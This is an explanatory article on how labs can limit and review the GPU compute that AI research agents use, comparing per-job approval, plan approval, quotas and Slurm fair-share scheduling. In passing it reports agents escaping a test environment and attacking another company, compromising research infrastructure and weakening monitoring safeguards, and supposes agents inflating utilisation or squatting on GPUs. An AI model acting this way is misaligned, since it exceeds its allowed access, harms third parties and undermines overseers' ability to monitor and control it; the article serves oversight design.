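# Compute budgets, quotas and spending limits for AI research agents

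## How AI research agents use a lab's compute

A compute budget for an AI research agent is a limit on the processing power the agent may use before a person must approve more. An AI research agent is an AI system that plans machine-learning experiments, writes the code, launches the runs and analyses the results with some independence. These agents now work inside AI companies, on the same clusters of graphics processors (GPUs) as the human researchers, and they start tasks faster than people can approve each one. A lab can still require approval for every task, or it can give the agents a share of the cluster, a quota, a fixed amount of compute or a spending limit and let them choose their own experiments within it.

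Both money and safety are at stake when agents use a lab's compute. A bad experiment costs as much as a good one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, recounted how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment that summer and attacked another company, Hugging Face. A compute limit would probably not have contained those agents, but it can restrict how much an agent does before somebody notices a problem.

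### Jobs, GPU-hours and schedulers

Researchers and agents use a cluster by submitting jobs. Each job includes the program to run, the number of GPUs it needs, and a time limit. A job stops when it reaches its time limit, even if it hasn't finished. Jobs range from tests that use one GPU for a few minutes to training runs that use thousands of GPUs for weeks.

The usual unit of account is the GPU-hour, which is one GPU held for one hour. Two GPUs held for three hours make 6 GPU-hours. A job that hangs and leaves its GPUs idle still uses up GPU-hours at the same rate, because nobody else can use those GPUs while the job holds them. Each job is submitted with a GPU count and a time limit, so a lab can calculate the most GPU-hours it could use and refuse it before it runs, instead of finding out about the usage afterwards.

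The scheduler is the software that manages the queue. Without human intervention, it determines which waiting job runs next, on which machines and for how long, and it can stop a running job to make room for another (preemption). If every job has to go through the scheduler, a limit set there applies whatever the agent has planned, as long as the agent cannot change the scheduler's settings or find compute elsewhere.

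### One experiment, from idea to result

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, divide AI research into coming up with ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Suppose an agent has the task of getting a small language model to learn from less data. With the steps at the cluster added, its work could go like this:

1. **Idea.** The agent proposes to change the order of the training examples. A person may have set the question, and could turn the idea down now, before it has cost a single GPU-hour.
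2. **Design.** The agent writes the code and prepares the data. A person could review both.
3. **Submission.** The agent asks for two GPUs for three hours. Per-job approval, the rule that a person must agree to each job before it runs, belongs at this step.
4. **Queue.** The scheduler compares the request with the limits in force and finds it a place. No person takes part, unless a rule sends some requests to one.
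5. **Run.** The agent watches the error rate and cancels the job if training goes wrong. A person could cancel it too, but only a person who is looking.
6. **Analysis.** The agent compares the result with a baseline and writes it up. A person could reject the conclusion, though by now the 6 GPU-hours are gone.
7. **Follow-up.** The agent submits twenty variants, for 120 GPU-hours. Or it asks for 40 GPUs for two days, which is 1,920 GPU-hours and 320 times the cost of the pilot.

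A refusal is most useful at the first step and less useful at each later one. The last step leads back to the third, so an agent can repeat this loop many times in a night if no person is involved. Most of the argument about budgets is over where in the loop to put a person, and for which jobs.

### How much OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI has published two accounts of how its researchers use agents, both titled *Research acceleration* (2026). The first, subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", appeared on 6 September and describes mid-August. The second, subtitled "The jagged frontier", appeared on 18 November.

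In October, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of AI models a day, and the 90th percentile was $23,000 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026).

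| Measure | October 2026 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent use per day, median researcher | $2,400 | over $600 |
| Agent use per day, 90th percentile | $23,000 | over $7,000 |
| Agent running time | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday |
| Researchers with a daily peak of four or more agents | over two thirds | rising |

The dollar amounts are based on the list prices that outside customers pay for OpenAI's models, not on the company's own costs. They cover only the reading, reasoning and writing that the models do. They exclude the GPU-hours of the experiments that the agents launch, which can cost thousands of dollars even when the agent itself costs only a few dollars to run.

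Kahn described the August figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but it measures hours of activity, not how much of that time was useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight-hour human day, including time used by subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for itself. By the same calculation, 5.7 agent-workdays are 45.6 agent-hours, or nearly two agents running around the clock for each researcher.

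Median daily spending rose from near zero in February to about $150 in June, according to Willison's (2026) description of a chart in the September report. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Emberson derived the rate in the title by fitting a trend to the company's figures. The rise from $600 in August to $2,400 in October fits that rate, although the median grew more slowly between September and October, by 62 percent. OpenAI cautioned that the rise has several possible causes, including a move to more expensive models. A lab that based its agents' limits on their August use would have found those limits badly out of date by October. With the 90th percentile at almost ten times the median, a single limit for everyone would hardly affect most researchers and would stop the heaviest users almost at once.

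The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a count of jobs than spending or running time is. In August 2026, it reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The company noted that the increase coincided with wider use of Codex, its coding agent, but also that it had much more compute than before. The added compute may explain part of the increase, since people with more GPUs run more experiments with or without agents.

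The agents also finish more of this work alone. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI estimated that the share of tasks agents completed successfully without human intervention rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to hand over. Either way, more tasks now run from instruction to result without a person stepping in.

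### Who authorises the compute

In September OpenAI said its staff still set research priorities, choose which ideas and findings deserve more work, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quoted the company as saying in November that "humans are still central to AI development". The Rundown AI reported that staff whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report complained about the agents' research judgment and credited humans with the ideas they were asked about behind the model GPT-6 Astra. The staff said Codex had helped to generate key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

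These decisions are at the top of the research process, and some of them are large. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs depended on after finding that agents had compromised research infrastructure. It put further restrictions on Astra in August, and researchers moved much of the freed compute to other models. The company's list does not include launching an ordinary experiment. It does include "scale", but without a number, so the word could cover going from two GPUs to 40 or from 40 to 10,000. A compute budget has to set the point in that range at which an agent must stop and ask.

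The September report gives no ceiling on the compute an agent may use, no job size above which a person must consent, and no account of who could give that consent. OpenAI may still have internal rules, and it would be odd for a company with clusters of that size to have none. Another lab may have published limits for its agents, but there is no well-known example to start from.

In an example from Anthropic that The Rundown AI relayed, Anthropic's model Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer's approval covered the change to a working system, but Claude had already used the compute needed for the diagnosis and tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Leading" here means completing most of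 a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The definition doesn't specify how closely a person supervises the compute used in the task.

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues recommended that AI companies start to track "AI permission lists" and the distribution of their compute, and they counted both among the easier things to measure. Difficulty of measurement therefore probably doesn't explain the gap in the public record. The designs for agents' budgets are still proposals. Parts of them come from rules that other institutions wrote for people: shares and quotas from cluster schedulers, expiring allocations from supercomputing centres, and limits that rise with rank from purchasing departments. No lab has publicly shown whether these rules suit agents.

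### What "unobserved" can mean

One worry about budgets is that agents will use compute unobserved. "Unobserved" can mean that there is no log, that no software checks the log, or that no person has looked at it, and each problem has a different remedy.

Missing logs are the easiest problem to fix. A scheduler can record who asked for which GPUs and for how long, but not what an agent was trying to find out. Agents can record much of this themselves. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs and written reasoning, which can make their work easier to audit than the same work by a human.

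Logs are of little use during a run unless a program checks them for signs of trouble. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring software to more activity, which implies that some had not been covered before. Monitoring software can also fail where it does run. According to an OpenAI incident report of 20 October, noted by EconoTimes, two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the company's ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning "is progressively diminishing", as Kahn reported.

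It is becoming common for a job to have perfect logs and constant software checks without any person ever looking at it. One agent can start a training run and another can watch it for problems while everybody is asleep. OpenAI's researchers give agents this monitoring task, and between August and mid-October the agents' estimated success rate without human help was 79 percent, compared with 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

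"Unreviewed compute" means compute that agents have used before any person has reviewed what they used it for, regardless of any logging or monitoring in the meantime. Per-job approval keeps this quantity at zero, at least on paper, and every alternative lets it rise. Good monitoring may make a given amount of unreviewed compute much less dangerous, but does not reduce it. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. By that standard, a person has reviewed the compute once they know what the jobs were for and have the power to stop them. A manager who reads only that the agents used 8,400 GPU-hours last week has not reviewed it.

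### Four questions for every design

Any arrangement for agents' compute, including per-job approval, has to answer these:

- How many GPU-hours can agents spend before a person looks?
- How many GPUs can they hold at once?
- How large can one job be?
- How long can it be until someone looks?

The answers depend on one another. If agents can hold at most *G* GPUs at once and a person checks on them at least every *T* hours, they can use at most *G* × *T* GPU-hours between checks. If they also have a budget of *B* GPU-hours for that period, the most they can use is the smaller of *B* and *G* × *T*. Job size needs its own question because a thousand small tests and one long training run may use the same number of GPU-hours, but only the training run produces a substantial new model that nobody asked for. A cap on job size alone doesn't limit the total if agents can submit as many jobs as they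 like.

An invented example can be used to compare designs. A cluster has 1,000 GPUs, which provide 24,000 GPU-hours a day, or 168,000 a week. A group of agents is entitled to 5 percent of that, or 8,400 GPU-hours a week, which is equivalent to 50 GPUs running continuously. On a normal day the group runs 200 jobs of 6 GPU-hours each, which uses exactly its daily share of 1,200 GPU-hours. A person who had to approve every job would have to review one about every seven minutes, day and night.

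However, normal use is a poor guide to how much compute a design lets agents use. Suppose nothing enforces the agents' 5 percent share, the rest of the cluster is idle, and a person reviews their work once a week. The agents could then use 168,000 GPU-hours between reviews, twenty times their share, and all of it could go to a single job. A hard cap of 50 GPUs reduces the maximum to 8,400 GPU-hours. Adding daily reviews reduces it to 1,200 on weekdays, but reviewers are away at weekends, so the agents could use 3,200 GPU-hours in the 64 hours between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday.

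A weekly budget of 8,400 GPU-hours allows the same total use as the 50-GPU cap, but it doesn't limit how many GPUs the agents can use at once. With only the budget in place and the cluster idle, the agents could take all 1,000 GPUs at midnight and use up the week's budget by half past eight.

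## The case for approving every job

The first argument for approving every job is that a reviewer can catch mistakes before the job uses any compute. A few minutes' reading can reveal that a job would train on the wrong dataset, or would take 40 GPUs where two would do. A lab that relies on a budget instead discovers these mistakes after the GPU-hours have been used.

Purdue University's RCAC tells cluster users in *Best Practices & Limitations* that an agent stuck in a loop, resubmitting a GPU job that keeps failing, can use up an allocation in hours. If a person had to approve each submission, the loop would probably end at the second or third identical request.

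Approval also links each job to a named person. Purdue RCAC's *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* makes users accountable for what an agent does under their account "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". Users can accept that more easily if they agreed to the job beforehand than if they learn of it from a bill.

The last argument is that approval records can help explain what happened after something goes wrong. An agent given the same instructions twice may act differently the second time, so rerunning it doesn't settle why it launched a particular job. Chan and colleagues expect logs to make agents' work easier to audit than humans' work, which weakens this argument. But an approval record shows what a person understood the job to be for before anyone knew the result, and a log may not.

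### Arizona's ban and Kempner's bounded loops

The University of Arizona has made this position a rule for its supercomputers. Its *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* defines agentic AI as an application or model that can execute system actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands, changing files, submitting or cancelling jobs, installing software and directing other agents. The definition covers a coding assistant that can run commands or submit jobs independently, but not an ordinary training run or a chatbot that only answers questions.

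The central rule on the University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* web page is that agents may not create, submit, modify or operate jobs, or execute system commands, without the user's explicit approval of the actions. This is stricter than per-job approval because it also covers commands that use no GPU.

The university also prohibits "autonomous AI workflows", in which an agent repeatedly acts without individual human approval until it reaches an objective, condition or threshold that the user has set. One of its examples is an agent that repeatedly modifies code, runs it and evaluates the results, which is more or less the research loop from design to follow-up. Others are resubmitting jobs based on earlier results and starting subagents. A budget does not make such a workflow acceptable under this wording, because an agent told to keep experimenting until it has used 120 GPU-hours is working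 towards a threshold. Safeguards that exist only in the agent's prompt do not make it acceptable either.

The University of Arizona's reasons are that agents may do things the researcher did not intend, start large numbers of jobs, use resources unexpectedly or get around safeguards, and that their behaviour may be hard to observe or reconstruct. Staff may stop anything that looks like an unsupervised agent before they know what the user intended, and researchers who repeatedly break the rules can lose access to the machines.

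Requiring approval for every job means someone can be held responsible for it. But the approver is the user, who wants the result, so the review is not independent.

Harvard's Kempner Institute gives nearly opposite advice to researchers on its AI cluster. Its *Agentic AI in Research* says many research agents work in a loop of designing, running, measuring and revising, and recommends giving the loop "a stopping criterion and a budget". It also advises researchers to check intermediate results at set points and "bound unattended runs". The institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* says an agent can work through a long task unattended in a batch job, subject to caps. The recommended mode for this refuses any action that would need approval, so the agent can do only what the researcher's rules already allow. Researchers still must not let the agent submit unbounded jobs without review.

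Both institutions hold the researcher responsible for whatever the agent does, but they disagree about when the researcher has to check it. Arizona's reasons mostly concern protecting other users of a shared machine. An AI company that owns its cluster may feel freer to take the risk, but its other research teams are in much the same position as Arizona's other users.

### The reviewer's day

The main objection to reviewing every job is that nobody has the time. In the example cluster, agents submit 200 jobs a day, which take ten person-hours to review at three minutes each. Agents also work on weekends, so the weekly total is 70 hours, nearly the work of two full-time employees.

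| Jobs per day | Review at three minutes each | Review at twenty seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 hours | 1 hour 7 minutes |
| 400 | 20 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1,600 | 80 hours | 8 hours 53 minutes |

The number of jobs, and so the reviewer's work, can double without any extra compute. For example, the same 1,200 GPU-hours a day could go to 400 jobs of 3 GPU-hours instead of 200 jobs of 6. Three doublings, to 1,600 jobs a day, are plausible, since median spending on agents at OpenAI quadrupled between August and October. Even at twenty seconds per review, 1,600 jobs would take one person about nine hours, and twenty seconds is little time to find out what a job is for.

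Review adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a larger job, which is the starting point for basing approval on job size. In *TasteVal*, a comparison of how well AI models and human experts choose experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) price a GPU-hour at $2.50 and an hour of an expert's time at $119. At those rates, a three-minute review costs about $6, which adds 40 percent to the $15 cost of a 6 GPU-hour job. The 1,920 GPU-hour follow-up costs $4,800, and even an hour's review would add only 2.5 percent.

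Waiting for approval may cost more than the reviewer's salary. An agent that runs three-hour experiments one after another can complete eight a day, or 56 a week. Now suppose a person must approve each one, and that this person answers instantly but works only from nine to five on weekdays. The agent starts experiments at nine, noon and three, then sits idle from six until the next workday, so it completes 15 a week.

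### How people respond to repeated requests

Coding agents already ask for permission many times a day, usually before they run a command or change a file. This provides some evidence of how people respond to such requests, though none of it comes from people approving jobs on a cluster.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93 percent. Both numbers come from ordinary use, and neither proves that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and should be approved.

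The August article also described an experiment that is more informative about attention. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published this to justify replacing the prompts with that classifier, and the testers had less to lose than engineers working on their own projects would. Still, the decline within a session is a problem for per-job approval, since a reviewer who spends twenty seconds on each job gets through the first fifty in 17 minutes.

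Reviewers approve fewer unsafe requests when they have more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them unsafe. With a conventional prompt, they took a median of 16 seconds and approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. When they also saw the original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps, they took 39 seconds and approved 32.5 percent. When they saw the same facts organised around the consequence of the action, they took 33 seconds and approved 24.2 percent, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance. A better screen might therefore make the twenty-second review somewhat more effective. But a reviewer of routine jobs would see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, and would have less reason to stay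 suspicious.

Many approval prompts leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, someone who sees only the name of a Python script approves it without knowing what it does. Job requests have the same weakness, because they show the GPU count and time limit but the reviewer has to read the code to learn what the job is for.

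The best evidence for approving every job comes from Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, about 20 percentage points more than those who had set standing rules in advance. They needed 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds a decision. But 18 prompts are too few for much of a habit to form. The people with standing rules had also mostly chosen to be asked, and they had themselves approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through in their group, so it is hard to count the result against rules themselves.

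In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They concluded that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. A lab should therefore be wary of giving an agent more freedom just because a reviewer approved its last hundred jobs.

All this weakens the claim that per-job approval ensures no compute goes unreviewed, because people can approve a job without reviewing it. In the worst case, the agents use all 8,400 of their weekly GPU-hours without review, even though someone approved every job, and the approvers are accountable for decisions they hardly made.

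### What is lost when people choose the experiments

A careful reviewer can cause a different loss by rejecting good experiments in favour of worse ones. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, gives some idea of how large that loss could be. Jaffe and Sherburn set eight open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as training a language model or selecting the data for one. AI models and 24 human experts, with at least two experts per task, designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same coding agent wrote all the code, so only the choice of experiments differed. Each attempt had one GPU and a budget of 40 GPU-hours.

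The baseline for each task was the best human attempt. The measure is the compute the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the model needed to reach it. For Claude Opus 5.5, this ratio was 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Taken at face value, the agent needs about 17 GPU-hours to get a result that takes an expert 40. If the ratio held for the example group, it would get as much out of about 3,650 GPU-hours with the agent deciding how to use them as it would out of 8,400 with people deciding.

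Choosing experiments is also slow. The experts worked a median of 67 hours per attempt, and the best attempts averaged about 49 proposed experiments, which suggests well over an hour of thought for each. An approver with three minutes per experiment is judging it much more superficially.

The 2.3 ratio may not hold for a whole lab. It rests on eight tasks, and the interval is wide. The tasks ran on a single GPU with fast, clean scoring, while frontier research uses far more hardware and often has no agreed measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the ratio for the older Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had not faced the harder version. The study also doesn't test how well agents choose which problem to work on.

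Nobody in the study approved an agent's experiments. It compares models choosing alone with experts choosing without AI help. A reviewer who rejects only obvious errors leaves the agent's other choices intact and keeps its advantage. Reviewers start to lose that advantage when they substitute their own scientific taste for the agent's.

The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This suggests that a person's time is better spent deciding whether a pilot's result justifies running twenty variants than approving the pilot itself.

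### Approving plans

Defenders of approval can accept most of this and change what the person approves. The agent submits one plan for twenty variants instead of twenty separate requests. The plan states the research question, lists the variants, and gives the total as 120 GPU-hours. The example group's 200 daily jobs become ten plans. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each takes two and a half hours, a quarter of the original time, even though the reviewer spends five times as long on each decision.

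People seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans its coding agent presents, against 3 percent of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than danger, but they at least suggest that users read the plans. NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, recommends explicit planning for difficult tasks on shared machines, because wrong commands can waste allocation time or launch unintended jobs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, cites the coding agent Devin as a product that already asks users to approve the plan instead of each step.

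But research plans change once results come in. Suppose the first five variants fail for the same reason, and a sensible agent would drop the other fifteen and try something else. If it needs a person's approval first, the lab is still approving every job, only in batches, and the agent still has to wait. If it can go ahead as long as it stays under 120 GPU-hours, it is choosing its own jobs, and the approved plan has become a discretionary budget.

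Approving a plan amounts to approving every job only if the plan describes every job the agent can run. A plan that lists each variant with its GPU count and time limit does this. But under a plan to "investigate the order of the training examples, up to 120 GPU-hours", the agent can run jobs the approver has never seen described, however carefully the approver read the plan. A lab that approves ten such plans every morning lets its agents decide how to use the whole day's 1,200 GPU-hours.

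## The case for standing shares and quotas

A lab could give its agents their 5 percent of the cluster as a standing share or quota, which the scheduler would apply to every job, instead of approving open-ended plans every morning. People would still decide how much compute the agents' work should get, but they might do so once a quarter.

The most detailed recent argument for standing shares and quotas is *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, published by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in October 2026. It explains why Ai2, where human researchers compete for the same GPUs, stopped ranking jobs one at a time and began to budget GPU time.

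### Ai2's switch from priorities to budgets

About 150 researchers at Ai2 share several thousand GPUs, and at any moment their requests total two to three times the number available. Under the old scheduler, researchers gave each job a priority and could exempt it from preemption. Each team had a limit on how many GPUs its exempt jobs could hold at once, but it could exceed that limit with preemptible jobs when GPUs were idle.

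Researchers soon worked around these rules. The queue was too slow for debugging, which requires GPUs almost immediately, so some people ran jobs that did nothing until they needed the GPUs. Ai2 calls this "squatting". There was no penalty for choosing high priority, and eventually every running job was labeled HIGH, while jobs with lower labels got no GPU time. Engineers on call spent most of their ticket time negotiating with the owners of exempt jobs on machines that needed maintenance.

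Ai2 first tried tighter control over how people set priorities, which is similar to approving each job. Then it gave important projects dedicated GPUs. But teams are ready to train at different times, so one team's GPUs sat idle while another team waited.

The new system gives each project a fraction of GPU time instead of particular GPUs, and managers divide that time down a hierarchy. PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026) gives an example from Ai2 in which a research programme gets 70 percent of the cluster and passes half of that to one project. The project is then entitled to 35 percent of the cluster, however many jobs other projects have waiting. Ai2 argues that nobody can forecast demand accurately, because it depends on the results of future experiments. Its leaders can still decide in advance how much each line of research matters. People now argue over who deserves GPUs when the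 leaders set the budgets, instead of job by job.

Ai2 combined the budgets with time-slicing. A job within its project's budget runs undisturbed for a guaranteed minimum time, after which the scheduler may stop it to let another job run. A job not covered by a budget can be preempted at any time. Teams can still squat on GPUs, but their idle jobs now use up their own GPU time.

Charging for the time a job holds GPUs is harder to game than rewarding high utilisation. Ai2 repeats a story from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to jobs with high utilisation. Users then put infinite loops in their code to inflate their utilisation. An agent told to keep utilisation high could easily do the same.

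Dominant resource fairness, introduced in that 2011 paper, is a rule for sharing several resources at once. It compares users by the resource each holds the largest fraction of. If an agent's simulations take 2 percent of a cluster's GPUs and 20 percent of its CPUs, the agent counts as using 20 percent. Measuring only GPUs would miss most of the load.

Ai2's 30-day trial went well by its own measures. According to PyTorchKR, teams received 98 percent of the GPU time they were owed, and the worst-served of 15 team allocations received 90 percent. The 90th-percentile wait for a debugging job fell from two hours to 30 seconds. Repairs that needed a person fell by 74 percent, because jobs left faulty machines automatically once their minimum time was up. The cluster was 98 percent occupied before and after the change, so the improvement came from dividing the time differently.

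Interactive sessions are now protected for at most eight hours, which will be too short for some work, and large jobs can still wait a long time because the free GPUs are scattered. The trial also doesn't show whether the research improved. But Ai2's old problems would probably be worse with agents, since an agent told to finish quickly could label every job urgent and start hundreds of idle jobs in an afternoon.

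### How fair share works

A fair share is a target fraction of a cluster. The scheduler enforces it by lowering the priority of anyone who has recently used more than their fraction. Kay and Lauder (1988) describe the method in *A Fair Share Scheduler*, which they developed for a computer shared by about 1,000 students and 100 staff. The machine's original scheduler divided time between running programs, so users could get more of the machine by starting more programs. Kay and Lauder divided it between users instead, and someone with twice as many shares as another user could do twice as much work in the long run.

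Their scheduler repeated three steps:

1. Every four seconds, it reduced each user's recorded usage slightly and added whatever the user had just consumed.
2. While a program ran, the scheduler pushed it back in the queue. The push was proportional to the owner's recorded usage and number of active programs, and inversely proportional to the square of the owner's shares.
3. Waiting programs gradually moved forward again, and the one at the front ran next.

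Counting a user's active programs in the second step removed the advantage of starting more of them.

The gradual reduction in the first step is called decay. Administrators set it by choosing a half-life, the time after which past usage counts for half as much. Kay and Lauder chose three days for the students, hoping they would spread their work over the week, but the students still didn't start their assignments early. The department also counted usage outside normal hours at a lower rate. For agents, a lower rate at night would move jobs into the hours when nobody is around to look at them.

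Slurm, a scheduler that many supercomputing centres and AI labs use, applies the same idea to jobs. It records usage based on what a job requests. BYU HPC, the supercomputing group at Brigham Young University, gives the example of a job that requests 1,000 processor cores but uses only one, where all 1,000 count towards the user's recorded usage. By default, Slurm counts only the time of ordinary processors, according to *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, part of the documentation from SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm. A lab has to set Slurm to count GPUs as well, or two jobs with the same number of processors would count equally even if one held eight times as many GPUs.

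Schoenfelder (2021), in *What is "current_period" in fairshare calculation?*, quotes Slurm's formula for the record:

*H* = *U*₀ + *D* × *U*₁ + *D*² × *U*₂ + …

Here *U*₀ is usage in the current period, *U*₁ is usage in the previous period, and *D* is a decay factor between zero and one. Slurm's default half-life is seven days, so with weekly periods *D* is 0.5. If the example group of agents used its full 8,400 GPU-hours in each of the last three weeks, those weeks add 8,400 + 4,200 + 2,100 = 14,700 GPU-hours to its record.

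Slurm's classic method then turns the record into a score between zero and one, called the fair-share factor. For a group at the top level of the cluster's accounts, SchedMD's *Depth-Oblivious Fair-share Factor* gives it as

*F* = 2^(−*U*/*S*)

where *U* is the group's fraction of all recorded usage and *S* is its fraction of the shares. OpenPBS's *Interface 1* has the same formula for a different scheduler. With a 5 percent share, the group's factor would be:

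| Fraction of recorded usage | *U*/*S* | Fair-share factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 0 | 1 |
| 5 percent | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | 2 | 0.25 |
| 20 percent | 4 | 0.0625 |

The fair-share factor is only one part of a job's priority. Slurm multiplies it by a weight and adds other terms, such as one for how long the job has waited. In one of SchedMD's sample configurations, the fair-share weight is 10,000 and waiting can add at most 1,000 points. A group whose usage rises from 5 percent to 20 percent loses 4,375 points per job, more than waiting can make up. Another term favours larger jobs unless the lab changes the setting. This is an odd default for agents, because their largest jobs are the ones people most want to look at.

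### Fair Tree, and agents that count as users

Since version 19.05, Slurm has by default used a different method called Fair Tree, which came from Brigham Young University. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* describes how the scheduler divides each account's share by its usage, *S*/*U*, and compares the result only among accounts at the same level of the tree. It sorts the accounts by this ratio, sorts the users inside each account the same way, and ranks all users in a single list. A user's factor is their rank, counted from the bottom, divided by the number of users, so the top user gets 1.

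Suppose a cluster has ten users in three accounts. The language team has five users, 60 percent of the shares and 50 percent of the usage, so its ratio of shares to usage is 1.2. The vision team has three users, 35 percent of the shares and 30 percent of the usage, for a ratio of about 1.17. The third account belongs to two agents and has 5 percent of the shares and 20 percent of the usage, for a ratio of 0.25. The language team's users get factors from 1.0 down to 0.6, the vision team's get 0.5 to 0.3, and the agents get 0.2 and 0.1.

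The agents would get the same 0.2 and 0.1 if they had used 6 percent instead of 20, as long as their account still came last. Fair Tree puts heavy users behind everyone else, whether their excess is small or huge. The factor can also jump. In *Understanding fairshare factor*, a discussion started by Kadlof (2022), another administrator explained that when only two accounts compete, the result looks extreme because it flips depending on which is ahead.

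For agents, the structure of the account tree matters more than the exact formula. In SchedMD's *Slurm Fairschare Configuration*, a 2020 support ticket, an administrator complained that giving each user shares favored departments with more people. If each agent counts as a user with its own shares, a lab's agents are together entitled to more of the cluster whenever somebody starts another one. Kay and Lauder fixed the same flaw for programs rather than agents. Putting all the agents under one account with a fixed 5 percent share avoids this, but the agents must then divide that share among themselves and their subagents.

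### An empty weekend

Fair-share scheduling orders the jobs in a queue but doesn't cap anyone's usage. According to SchedMD's documentation, the fair-share factor never cuts anyone off, and jobs from groups that have already had more than their share run "when the machine would otherwise go idle". Bennett (2020) pointed out in *Multifactor priority configuration*, a post to a Slurm mailing list, that even users with zero shares can start jobs on a quiet cluster.

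Suppose nobody else submits jobs to the example cluster over the weekend. The agents can use all 1,000 GPUs for 48 hours, or 48,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly six times their weekly share. Their factor could fall to 0.0625 or lower on Saturday without limiting their use, because no other jobs are competing for the GPUs.

This lowers their priority afterwards, though not for long. Suppose the cluster was full until Friday, with the agents using exactly their 5 percent share, and recorded usage has a half-life of seven days. By Sunday night the agents account for about 22 percent of recorded usage, and the classic formula gives them a factor of about 0.05, down from 0.5. If they then run nothing while other people fill the cluster, the factor recovers to 0.22 after one week and 0.47 after two. ASU Research Computing's *FairShare Scheduling on Agave* gives similar figures for a cluster at Arizona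 State University, where 10,000 core-hours of usage count as about 650 after four weeks and the score recovers from 0.5 to 0.96 in that time.

With a short half-life, the penalty fades within days. In SchedMD's *User wise Fairshare configuration*, a support engineer calculated that a half-life of one day removes 96.9 percent of an idle user's recorded usage in five days. Bennett suggested tying the half-life to the longest job that the cluster allows, so that a two-week job affects priority for about two weeks. Whatever the half-life, a person reviewing the agents' work should look at the raw usage records, because with a half-life of one day, the decayed figures would include less than 1 percent of what the agents had used a week earlier.

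A low factor doesn't stop a job that is already running, either. If the agents start a seven-day job on all 1,000 GPUs on Saturday morning, everybody who comes in on Monday is ahead of them in the queue but still has to wait until the following Saturday, unless the lab also has a preemption rule. Ai2's time-slicing solves this problem.

Kay and Lauder knew that a user could build up very large usage while the machine was quiet. They worried that when other people logged in, this user would barely get enough time to quit a program. They called this "marooning" and adjusted the scheduler to prevent it. Using idle time on a teaching computer harmed nobody, and the scheduler was meant only to share the machine when several people wanted it at once. A lab may also want to restrict what agents do before anyone checks on them, but fair share was not designed for that.

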